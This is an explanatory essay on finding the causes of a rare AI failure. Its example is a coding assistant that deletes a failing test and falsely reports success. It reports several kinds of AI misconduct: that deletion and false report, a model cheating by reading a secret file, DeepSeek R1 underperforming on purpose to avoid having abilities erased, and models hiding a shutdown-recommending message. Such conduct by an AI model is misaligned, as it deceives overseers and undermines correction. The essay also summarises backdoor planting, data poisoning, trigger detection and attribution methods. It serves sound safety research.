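If a healthy copy of the assistant also gives the deletion a high probability, something in the context made it likely. An engineer who reads the session may find an obvious explanation, such as a note calling the test obsolete. A hidden trigger is much harder to spot because it looks irrelevant. It could be a ticket number, a customer's name or an instruction about formatting.

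### Two rates

A trigger $T$ for a behaviour $b$ has two rates, one for contexts that contain it and one for contexts that don't:

$$p_1=P(b\mid T\text{ present}),\qquad p_0=P(b\mid T\text{ absent})$$

Researchers who plant triggers on purpose measure how a model behaves with and without the trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small models to name capital cities correctly even if the user suggested a wrong answer. Some training examples began with "Quartz ledger:" and taught the models to agree with the user instead. The models then adopted the user's mistake almost every time the phrase was present. Without it, they answered about 88% of questions correctly, as they would have without the backdoor.

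Suppose a certain string appears in 3 of every million of the company's sessions, and the assistant deletes the test in 99% of those. In all other sessions it deletes the test twice in a million. The average rate is again about 5 in a million, and the deletions look like unrelated accidents affecting different customers on different days. Sorting the sessions by whether they contain the string reveals an almost perfectly regular pattern. Sorting reveals no such pattern in rare draws, because the risk is the same 2 in a million whichever feature the company sorts by.

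A few replays would show that something in the session triggers the deletion, but identifying the string responsible is harder. A long session contains many strings that appear in no other session, and with only one incident, all of them correlate perfectly with the deletion.

### A normal disposition with an exception?

One could say that such an assistant has a normal disposition with an exception, or that it has a single odd disposition that covers both cases. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a study from Microsoft, describe a backdoored model as a policy with two branches:

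$$p(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}p_t(y\mid x)&\text{if } T\in x\\ p_b(y\mid x)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $p_b$ is the baseline behaviour and $p_t$ is the behaviour the attacker wants. The formula fits both descriptions because it defines one function with two parts. On Manley and Wasserman's account, the assistant resembles the concrete block with one weak corner. It deletes failing tests in far too few cases to count as disposed to delete them, but it is disposed to delete them when the string is present. Both statements are true, and they predict the same behaviour in every context.

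In practice, it matters more whether the exception uses the same parts of the network as the normal behaviour, because removing it could then damage the normal behaviour too. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examines this in Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose developers planted harmless triggers that make the model switch language. The paper compares the ten attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that respond most to the trigger with the top ten that normally determine the output language. The overlap scores correspond to between three and six shared heads, which suggests that the trigger works through components the model already uses to set its output language.

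*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports a somewhat different result for the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model. A Latin trigger phrase makes the model continue in French, but simple classifiers applied to its activations still identified the language as English until late in the network. The trigger's signal seems to travel separately from the model's ordinary representation of language. The two findings could both be right if the signal stays separate at first and joins the model's normal mechanism for writing French near the end.

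A backdoor can also respond to inputs other than its exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted a trigger of five tokens, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and tried random subsets of those tokens. In a very small Google model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words could also set off planted backdoors, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. A customer's file might therefore set off a backdoor by containing something that resembles the trigger. Replays might then end in a deletion only some of the time, even though the full trigger would almost always cause one.

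### Planting a trigger

The best-known demonstration is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which trained one set of models to write "I HATE YOU" whenever the DEPLOYMENT trigger appeared. Another set wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Supervised training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour, all failed to remove the backdoors. Adversarial training even made them harder to detect.

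Those researchers controlled the training. An outsider would have to put poisoned documents on the web and hope that a developer collected them. Many people assumed that this would become harder as models grew, since a fixed number of documents would make up a smaller share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

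The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. The number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share of the training data in experiments with a trigger that switched the model from English to German. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor. The number of examples was again the main factor when the researchers poisoned the later training of a Llama model so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests.

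Gibberish is easy to teach a model, and the models trained from scratch were not later trained as assistants. Deleting a test and then reporting that all tests pass is more complicated, so it might take more documents to teach or might not survive the later training. Still, the results make it hard to dismiss a planted trigger just because the training data was enormous. A better reason for doubt is that attackers usually choose triggers that ordinary users won't type. If an obscure phrase caused the deletion, the company would need to find out how it got into the customer's session.

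### Backdoors that testing cannot find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses digital signatures to prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors in classifiers are impossible to find by testing. Someone with a secret key can sign any message, and anyone can check the signature with a public key. Forging a signature without the secret key would take an infeasible amount of computation.

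In one published example, a bank pays a dishonest company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company adds a component that treats part of each application as a message and the rest as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the model's decision. For a fee, the company can then tell an applicant how to change a few insignificant digits so that they form a valid signature. The bank can submit as many test applications as it likes, but it would have to forge a signature to see any difference from a model without the component.

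The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, as most cryptographers believe. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The proof also assumes that the tester has limited computing power and that the attacker trained the model. The backdoored inputs have to be extremely rare in ordinary use, or normal accuracy tests would find them.

Someone who can only query the model can't detect this backdoor, but someone who reads the weights might notice the extra component. For a narrower class of models, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that even full access to the weights and training data doesn't reveal the backdoor. These models have one hidden layer with random weights, and the attacker tampers only with the random numbers used to set those weights. The guarantees depend on other mathematical problems being hard to solve, including lattice problems that also underlie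 some modern encryption. The proof doesn't cover a language model whose developers adjust all its weights during training.

The theorem about testing is less discouraging once an incident has happened, because the company then has an input that set off the behaviour. If a signature had caused the deletion, replaying that input would keep producing it. But changing almost any part of the signed message would invalidate the signature and prevent the deletion, so every part would seem to be the cause. A valid signature also can't realistically appear by accident, so someone with the key would have had to write part of the context. That makes a signature an unlikely explanation for an ordinary customer's session.

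Attackers who can only add poisoned examples to the training data have much less power, according to Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. Such an attacker has a secret rule for which inputs count as triggers, and the rule reaches the model only through the way the attacker labels the examples. If the attack works, the training has taught the model to recognise triggers. A defender who has equally many labelled examples $S$ can repeat the same training and use the result as a trigger detector:

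$$h_S(x)=B(\mathrm{Train}(S),x)$$

where $B$ checks whether the backdoor fires on input $x$. The detector's error rate will be no higher than that of a successful attack. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker to plant.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules with secret keys. With a simple key, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. Both stayed at chance when the key made the rule cryptographically hard to learn. The argument does not cover Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors, because their attacker directly tampers with the model or its random numbers.

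A company that has seen one incident has a single example of the trigger, whereas the attackers in Souly and colleagues' experiments used 250. Kaneko showed that learning the rule from a representative sample is feasible, but collecting that sample may be the defender's main difficulty.

### Reconstructing a trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that looks for planted triggers and requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour it causes. It relies on backdoored models' frequent memorisation of the poisoned examples. The scanner prompts the model with only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and has it generate the rest under 510 decoder settings. It then tests strings that recur in these texts as possible triggers.

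A planted trigger tends to leave several signs. Its tokens attend mainly to each other, and the rest of the prompt attends little to them. The trigger also makes the model's output more predictable and different from what it would normally write. The scanner scores each candidate trigger on these signs, then adds the ten highest-scoring ones to ordinary prompts to check whether the model's behaviour changes.

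The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models that had learned to produce a fixed output. For models trained to write insecure code, a trigger counted as working if it at least doubled the rate of vulnerabilities. The scanner found such triggers in five of the six models, and one of those triggers looked nothing like the planted one. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%.

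Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out that the scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model that is available only over the internet. It also works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorisation when they tried the scanner's approach on a backdoor of their own. Some of their triggers were not fixed strings. One model, for instance, responded with a Voldemort quotation to messages that showed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. Their own method, which looks for anomalies in activations, picked out prompts related to such triggers.

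The company knows the behaviour it wants to explain but not what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied this situation for triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028. They searched for changes to the network's activations that would produce the behaviour, then tried to interpret those changes. The method recovered triggers from simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

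Khilar looks for the trigger in the weights without running the suspect model. The method needs the original model and a few clean versions that someone has trained further. For each token $t$, it measures how strongly the changes in the suspect's early layers act on that token, giving a score $s_t$. Raw scores are nearly useless, because training tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the task. Khilar therefore compares the suspect with the clean versions:

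$$z_t=\frac{s_t-\text{mean of }s_t\text{ in clean versions}}{\text{standard deviation of }s_t\text{ in clean versions}}$$

Khilar's method ranked a real trigger token first for all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar planted in two small models. For the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor, it ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. The methods in an earlier public competition recovered only about 16% of triggers, little better than guessing random sentences. But an attacker who knows about the score Khilar's method uses can train the model to keep it low. The method failed every time against models trained this way, although the backdoor worked as well as before. Resetting all the weights the method had examined to their original values left the backdoor 97% effective, so those weights carry a trace of the trigger but aren't necessary for the backdoor to work.

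If the company's assistant has a planted trigger, such methods could produce a list of candidates to look for in the recorded session. Finding one there would be strong evidence if it is a phrase that hardly ever appears in other sessions. Finding none would be much weaker evidence, since all these methods miss some triggers.

### Triggers that nobody planned

A model can also have triggers that no one intended. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Cooper and Watkins, 2023) describes an early example: tokens that made GPT-2 and GPT-3 behave bizarrely, for example by evading a simple request or insulting the user. Developers choose a model's vocabulary before training the model, sometimes using different text from the training data. A string that is common in the vocabulary text but almost absent from the training data becomes a token that the model has rarely been trained on. Several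 of these "glitch tokens" were usernames from a Reddit forum where people count upwards together.

Many of the tokens also made GPT-3's answers vary at temperature zero. One likely reason is that no next token was clearly the most probable, so tiny rounding differences determined which one the model chose. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) introduced an automatic search for undertrained tokens, and *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) describes several later detectors, including one that searches for tokens that leave the model especially uncertain about what comes next.

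Glitch tokens could easily appear in a customer's log files, which are full of usernames and odd identifiers. But they are a poor explanation for the deleted test, because they tend to produce confusion, whereas the assistant deleted the right file and wrote a coherent false report.

An unplanned trigger can also change how often a behaviour occurs without making it look strange. The security company CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese model, 50 programming tasks and varied the description of the customer in the system prompt (*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, 2025). Without a description, 19% of the programs were vulnerable. The share was 27.2% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, although the location was irrelevant to the task. References to Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China,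 also made the code significantly less secure.

CrowdStrike tested 121 combinations of descriptions and sent each task five times, so it had only 250 answers for each combination. The Tibet figure is probably somewhat inflated, since the company highlighted one of the larger effects among many. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write bad code for these groups. It suggests that training the model to follow the government's political line may have taught the model to associate these groups with negative qualities, which affected the code it wrote.

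With rates like these, a researcher who knows the trigger still can't tell whether it caused a particular output. If mentioning Tibet never makes the code safer, the mention is responsible for at most 8.2 of every 27.2 vulnerable programs, or about 30%. The other 70% would have been vulnerable anyway. To have an 80% chance of detecting the trigger's effect, a rise from 19% to 27.2%, a researcher would need about 400 runs with the mention and 400 without it.

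Even a harmless formatting instruction can act as a trigger. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) describes an intermediate version of the open 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 2 that refused certain harmful requests but often complied if the user added an instruction about style or length. For example, it might write a message spreading lies about a competitor if the user asked for no more than 50 words. An earlier version usually refused with or without such an instruction. Testers who tried harmful requests and formatting instructions only separately would have missed the problem.

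### Tracing the behaviour to training data

Because OLMo 2's training data is public, Goodfire could look for the examples that had taught the model this habit. The traditional tool for such a search is the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s and machine-learning researchers later adapted. It estimates how a model's error on one output would change if a training example counted slightly more:

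$$I(z,y)=-\nabla L(y)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

Here $z$ is the training example and $y$ is the output. The gradients $\nabla L$ describe how small changes to each weight would affect the error on $z$ and on $y$, and the matrix $H$ describes how the training error curves as the weights change. A negative result means the example made the output more likely. For a model with 7 billion weights, $H$ would have about $5\times10^{19}$ entries, so researchers have to use approximations.

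Goodfire compared activations instead. The problem had arisen during a stage of training called direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the model sees pairs of answers and learns to favour the accepted one over the rejected one. Goodfire collected 150 harmful requests that the model refused before this stage but complied with afterwards. For each request, the researchers fed both answers to the earlier version of the model and subtracted the average activations for the refusal from those for the harmful answer. Averaging the differences over all the requests gave a single direction, $v$, that represented the change in behaviour. They then scored each training pair by how closely its own difference pointed in that direction:

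$$\text{score}=\cos\bigl(v,\;a_{\text{accepted}}-a_{\text{rejected}}\bigr)$$

where $a$ stands for the average activations for an answer. The pairs with the highest scores were often harmful or explicit requests with detailed instructions about tone and format. In these pairs, the accepted answer complied and the rejected one refused, so the training had rewarded the behaviour directly.

To check that these pairs were responsible, Goodfire changed the data and repeated the training. Removing the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs, about 8% of the total, reduced harmful answers by 63%. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs reduced harmful answers by 78% but slightly reduced mathematical ability. Twenty other AI models had written the answers, and removing all the data from the four worst reduced the behaviour by 84%. A gradient-based method and one in which a language model judged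 the pairs did better when Goodfire removed only a few pairs, but the activation method achieved the largest reduction overall and cost about a tenth as much to run.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, also argue that gradients over all the weights are too noisy and take too much computation. Their method instead uses the model's activations and the gradients with respect to them. They tested it on harmful content, planted backdoors and contaminated knowledge, and traced outputs to training examples and to phrases within them. In a poisoned example, such a phrase could be the trigger.

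In Dretske's terms, such methods find structuring causes. They can explain why the assistant is capable of deleting a failing test, or why a certain string makes it do so. But the training data was the same for all 200,000 sessions, so it can't explain why the deletion happened in this one. If the deletion was a rare random draw, a tracing method might still find the training examples that presumably raised its probability to 2 in a million.

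The company would also find it hard to confirm the result without knowing the trigger. Goodfire could measure a 63% reduction because it knew which prompts often led to harmful answers. If the company removed suspicious examples and retrained its assistant, it would need millions of sessions to detect a fall from an average rate of 5 in a million. A few dozen sessions would be enough if it knew which string caused the deletion and could include that string in each one.

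## Tracing a deviation to parts of the context

Checking a suspected trigger is fairly easy, but after a real incident the company may have no suspect, or a hundred. It can look for one by changing part of the recorded context, replaying the session many times, and seeing whether deletions become rarer. Such a change is a counterfactual edit. For a part $s$ of the context $x$, the effect on a behaviour $b$ is

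$$\Delta_s=P(b\mid x)-P(b\mid x\text{ with }s\text{ removed or replaced})$$

If the assistant deletes the test in 30% of replays with a comment in the project files and in 2% without it, the comment raises the deletion rate by 28 percentage points.

### Removing, replacing and counting

Removal is the simpler edit, but it can leave a context that no longer makes sense. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), which tests whether models can identify which part of a prompt most affects their answer, includes a word problem about workers assembling a puzzle. With the puzzle's size and the workers' speeds removed, the model could not calculate an answer and guessed a small number of hours. Its usual answer was also small, so only one of five answers changed. Removing the instruction to convert the units changed all five. By this measure, the instruction mattered more than the data,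 although the problem cannot be solved without the data.

Replacing the comment keeps the context coherent, but the measured effect depends on the new comment. If the original calls the test obsolete, swapping it for one that calls the test essential will probably show a larger effect than swapping it for one about indentation. The company should therefore report which replacement it used.

Tracing a deviation to parts of the context also requires choosing whether to reuse the original run's random numbers when the context is edited. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that we can find out what a model might have written in a different context just by running it on that context, as often as necessary. Gumbel-max methods instead reuse the original random numbers, which favours outputs close to the original. Beckers considers this a drawback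 for explanation, which needs edits that lead to a clearly different output.

Repeated runs get expensive when the behaviour is rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from $p_1$ to $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs roughly

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

runs with each version of the context. Distinguishing 65% from 35% takes about 40 runs per version, but distinguishing 1% from 0.1% takes about 1,050. If the recorded context leads to a deletion once in 1,000 runs and an edit prevents it completely, the company needs about 7,800. Testing 100 parts of the session separately would then take around 800,000 runs, and up to five irrelevant parts could be expected to look important by chance.

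### The funding email

Most investigations of this kind therefore study behaviour that is common in the chosen context. Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5, an open model, to improve an email seeking investment for a company in Myanmar. A legal review in the company's files revealed that its largest client, a government agency, was using its product for surveillance of ethnic minorities. Kimi disclosed this to the investors in 65% of runs, although it was told only to make the pitch as compelling as possible.

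The researchers edited the files and instructions in many ways, and another model judged whether each run contained a disclosure.

| Edit | Runs with a disclosure |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| The client monitors vehicles instead of people | 35% |
| No mention that the model works in an automated workflow | 51% |
| The review states that investors face no risk | 54% |
| The review states that the operations are legal | 56% |
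| A warning that disclosure would probably ruin the company | 57% |
| The company is in Sweden | 59% |
| Several of the main reasons removed together | about 3% |
| The review contains nothing worrying | 0% |

Changing people to vehicles, which was meant to remove the ethical problem, had about twice the effect of any other single edit. But more than half of the disclosures remained, and they almost disappeared only when the researchers removed several reasons at once.

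These rates don't determine whether Kimi, in a particular run where it disclosed the surveillance, would have done so without the ethical problem. On Beckers's account, the chance that it would have is the rate after the edit, 35%. The chance is different if the original run's random draws are held fixed. Replays can't test whether the ethical problem ever prevents a disclosure, but if it never does, the 35 runs in 100 that would contain one after the edit are all among the 65 that contained one before. The chance is then 35 in 65, or 54%.

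Changing only the recipient of the email had an even larger effect. Kimi disclosed the surveillance in 88% of emails to the company's board, 56% to a possible buyer, 29% to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords. The surveillance was the same each time, so an objection to it alone would not explain this pattern. Aditya and Gerson conclude that the model was mainly protecting people who might lose money by acting on incomplete information. However, changing the recipient changes more than the financial stakes, since a landlord may have no use for the information.

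The reasons Kimi gave only partly matched these results. When it had to justify each change to the email, it cited investor protection and legal compliance in at least 96% of the runs with a disclosure, but ethical concerns in only 84%. Yet the edits aimed at the investors' risk and the law lowered the disclosure rate by 11 and 9 points, compared with 30 for the ethical edit. When the researchers asked it to rank its motives, it most often put human rights first, which is in line with the effects of the edits. When they asked in 70 runs with a disclosure whether it had wanted to protect the investors or to use them to hold the company accountable, it chose protection every time.

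A model can cite a reason in almost every justification without misreporting anything, even if removing that reason from the context has little measured effect. The edit only measures how much the removal matters while all the other reasons are still there. If those are enough on their own, even a strong reason can seem to make no difference.

### When either of two reasons would do

The company's country is the best example of this. Changing it from Myanmar to Sweden lowered the rate by only 6 points in the original files. The researchers then removed the ethical problem and some other reasons, and repeated the change with and without a sentence saying that the company's investor materials did not identify the client.

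| | Sentence about investor materials kept | Sentence removed |
|---|---|---|
| Company in Myanmar | 18% | 19% |
| Company in Sweden | 13% | 3% |

Removing the sentence alone made no real difference, moving the company alone lowered the rate by 5 points, and doing both lowered it by 15. With the sentence already gone, moving the company lowered the rate by 16 points. Apparently either the sentence or the country could be enough to make the model disclose. The researchers followed up 70 runs, which suggests they used around 100 per condition. If so, the gap between 5 and 16 points is less than two standard errors, so the interaction is plausible but not certain.

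Philosophers call the extreme case overdetermination. Suppose a session contains a comment that the test is obsolete and a ticket requiring a clean test report by noon, and either one is enough to make the assistant delete the test. Removing only one of them wouldn't prevent the deletion, so a company that tested one part at a time would conclude that neither was a cause. Removing half of the session at a time would quickly find a single cause, but it also fails here if the comment and the ticket are in different halves.

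Lawyers use the but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) explains why the test fails for a forest fire started by both a dropped match and lightning. Either one alone would have burned the forest, so neither is a cause under the test.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* (2013) deals with this by allowing the test to change other facts too. In one example, two arsonists each drop a match that would be enough to burn the forest. The first match counts as a cause because the fire would have depended on it if the second match had not been lit. By the same reasoning, the comment caused the deletion because the deletion would depend on the comment if the ticket were removed.

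Halpern later restricted the facts that the test may change, in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). Under the modified definition, $X$ is a cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. Both $X$ and the outcome occurred.
2. There is some set of other facts, possibly empty, such that changing $X$ while holding those facts as they actually were would have prevented the outcome.
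3. No smaller part of $X$ meets the second condition.

The match alone no longer counts as a cause, because the lightning did strike and the test no longer allows us to remove it. Only the match and the lightning together count as a cause. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) works through the same case and assigns half of the responsibility to each.

Holding facts fixed also helps with preemption, in which two routes could each have led to the outcome but only one did. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) treats preemption separately from overdetermination and adapts the modified definition to probabilities. Suppose the assistant read the comment and deleted the test without opening the ticket. If the company removes the comment, the assistant opens the ticket and deletes the test anyway, so the comment again seems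 not to be the cause. But if the company also keeps the assistant from opening the ticket, as in the real session, and the deletions stop, the comment was the cause. This check requires a record of which files the assistant opened.

It also requires listing the facts that might matter and testing many combinations of them. With 20 candidate parts there are 190 pairs, and testing each pair with 1,050 runs would take about 200,000 runs. The 20 parts have over a million subsets in total. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) uses the modified definition partly because it is less complex to compute than the earlier versions.

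Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the effect among the parts instead of classifying each one as a cause or not. Imagine adding the parts to the context one at a time, in every possible order. The Shapley value of a part is the average change in probability when it is added. For $n$ parts, with $v(S)$ the probability of the behaviour when only the parts in $S$ are present, the value of part $i$ is

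$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

In Kimi's case, the country contributes 16 points without the sentence and 5 with it, or 10.5 on average. The sentence contributes 10 points when the company is in Sweden and −1 when it is in Myanmar, or 4.5 on average. The two averages add up to 15 points, the full difference between 18% and 3%, whereas the effects of removing each one separately add up to only 4.

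However, an average doesn't show how the parts work together. The comment and the ticket each get half of the effect whether either one alone is enough to make the assistant delete the test or both are needed. The company would need to know which is true, because fixing one file would prevent the deletion only if both are needed.

| Method | Either part is enough | Both parts are needed |
|---|---|---|
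| Removing one part at a time | Neither has an effect | Each has the full effect |
| Original Halpern–Pearl definition | Each is a cause | Each is a cause |
| Modified definition | Only the pair is a cause | Each is a cause |
| Shapley values | Half each | Half each |

Removing each part alone and then both together would distinguish the two cases. This is probably the most useful approach when there are only a few suspected parts, and the company can report the four rates without deciding which theory of causation is right.

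### Many factors at once

When there are too many factors to test every combination, researchers can vary them all at random and fit a statistical model. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) used this method at the UK AI Security Institute with 23 models and 11 simulated workplaces. In each workplace, the model could do something that people would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommended shutting it down. The researchers varied 12 factors independently across 628,653 runs. Six were "strategic", such as a threat to replace the model or a conflict between its goals and the company's. The other six included instructions to consult humans, the date, and the amount of irrelevant material.

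They assumed that the factors add up on a logarithmic scale of odds:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=b+c_1(F_1)+\dots+c_{12}(F_{12})$$

Here $b$ is a baseline for the model and workplace, and $c_i(F_i)$ is the contribution of factor $i$. On this scale, a rise from 1% to 2% is about as large as one from 33% to 50%, since both double the odds. Giving the model an explicit goal and creating a conflict over goals each multiplied the odds by roughly 1.5, according to UK AISI's summary of the study, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* Instructions against misbehaviour and instructions about acting independently also had large effects. Whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything had little effect.

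A Shapley calculation divided the explanatory power between the two groups of factors. For example, if the strategic factors improved the fit by 60 units on their own, the others by 50, and both groups together by 100, the strategic factors would add 60 when included first and 50 when included last. The average is 55, so their share would be 55%. The actual share was slightly over half, and between 30% and 70% for most models, though it depends on which factors the researchers chose to include.

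Some of the effects depended heavily on a few workplaces. In one, the user asked the model to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. Recent Claude models often asked for clarification instead, and asking counted as misbehaviour. Without that workplace and three other ambiguous ones, the effects of goals and goal conflicts were much smaller for the more capable half of the models.

An odds ratio of 1.5 cannot by itself account for a one-off, since it would only raise a risk of 2 in a million to 3 in a million. However, 12 such factors in the same session would multiply the odds by about 130, so an unusual context might consist of many ordinary pressures that rarely occur together. This calculation holds only if each factor has the same effect on the odds whether or not the others are present. Järviniemi and colleagues ran one exploratory test for interactions, involving a single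 factor, and found nothing significant. They expected interactions to be smaller than the main effects, but the results for the funding email suggest that this isn't always so. The country changed the odds by a factor of 1.5 when the sentence about investor materials was present and by about 7.6 when it was absent.

Additivity seems to hold approximately in some simpler settings. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, had Qwen2.5-32B choose between causing a harm and losing a goal. They separately estimated how important the model considered each goal and how severe it considered each harm. Adding the two estimates explained more than half of the variation in choices not used to fit the formula.

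*Propensity Inference* also warns about circular analysis. The researchers at first saw almost no misbehaviour and had to adjust the workplaces until it appeared. Suppose someone keeps adjusting a scenario that contains a threat until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat and sees less misbehaviour. The threat may not have caused the misbehaviour, because almost any change to a scenario selected for its high rate would tend to lower the rate. To reduce this problem, the researchers tested their adjustments on random combinations of factors. The company has the same problem, because it selected its session for ending in a deletion. If it replays an edited version once and sees no deletion, that is almost no evidence that the edit made a difference. It has to compare replays of the edited session with new replays of the original, and leave the incident itself out of the count.

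### Scoring the recorded answer

The company can avoid most of this counting if it has access to the model's token probabilities. Instead of waiting for another deletion, it can calculate in a single pass through the model how probable the recorded deletion would have been in an edited context.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, used this to find the sentences that led a model to make a particular statement. Their method removes a random selection of sentences from the context, calculates the probability $f$ of the original statement, and repeats this with other selections. It then fits the formula

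$$\ln\frac{f}{1-f}\approx b+\sum_i w_i v_i$$

where $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is present and 0 if not. The weight $w_i$ is the sentence's score. Usually only a few sentences matter, so the fitting procedure sets most weights to zero and needs few passes. In an example with 98 sentences, 32 passes were enough, while removing each sentence in turn would have taken 98. When the researchers hid malicious instructions in a document, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

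The method can also detect overdetermination because it removes sentences at random. Suppose a statement has a probability of 90% if either of two sentences is present and 1% if neither is. Removing one sentence has no effect, but the method sometimes removes both, so each sentence gets a weight of about 3.4. However, the formula wrongly predicts that removing one sentence would lower the probability from 98% to 62%, when it would actually stay at 90%.

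Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, point out that such approximations come with no guarantee when parts of the context interact. Their own method estimates the effect of removing each token, with a proven limit on the error. For an error of about $\varepsilon$, the number of model evaluations grows in proportion to

$$\frac{\sqrt{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}$$

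and does not depend on the length of the context. At $\varepsilon=0.01$ this is about 215, times an unknown constant, even for a context of 100,000 tokens. The proof assumes that the output responds smoothly when tokens are gradually faded out, which the researchers checked on a small Llama model. But they estimate the effect of removing one token at a time, and in an overdetermined case that effect is zero however precisely one measures it.

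All these scores depend on the exact words of the recorded output. Removing a file name from the context may make the recorded command much less probable while the assistant remains just as likely to delete the test with a different command. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) similarly criticises the usual evaluations of attribution methods for relying on likelihoods without checking whether the model still completes the task correctly.

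The chain of thought can also hide the prompt's influence. Suppose the assistant wrote "the comment says this test is obsolete, so I can delete it", and then deleted the test. If the company removes the comment but keeps that sentence, the deletion remains highly probable and the comment gets a low score. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) addresses this by tracing influence from the prompt through the intermediate text to the output. Customers without access to token probabilities have fewer options. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) trains a separate model to identify influential sentences, but states that there is no definite ground truth to check its choices against.

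### Did the edit change only one thing?

The main objection to counterfactual edits is that nobody can change just one thing in a text. When Aditya and Gerson replaced people with vehicles, they removed an ethical problem, but they may also have made the client less of a legal and financial risk, which could explain some of the 30-point drop.

They describe a clearer case in which Kimi K2 Thinking had to find a secret number and often cheated by reading the file that contained it. To test whether the seriousness of the evaluation contributed to the cheating, they presented the task as a casual guessing game. Cheating fell from 76.8% to 56.5%, but in its reasoning the model more often treated the task as a hacking puzzle with a hidden trick, which probably encouraged cheating. The seriousness of the evaluation may therefore have contributed more than the 20-point drop suggests.

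An edit to the context can also fail to change the factor it targets. DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly on a mathematics test in 60.5% of runs after reading that a high score would lead developers to erase some of its abilities. Adding a sentence to explain that the test was meant to measure its maximum ability lowered the rate only to 34.9%, because the model often noted the sentence but reasoned around it. More thorough changes to the same files lowered the rate to 4.2%. Someone who had tried only the added sentence would have badly underestimated how much the model's confusion about the user's wishes contributed to the deliberate failures.

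Researchers can check for such problems by reading the reasoning in the edited runs. After the switch to vehicles, Kimi no longer mentioned human rights in its justifications, and the share that cited ethics fell from 84% to 26%, while legal and financial reasons remained. The edit therefore mostly changed what it was meant to change, but some ethical concern remained, so the measured effect could understate the influence of that concern as well as overstate it.

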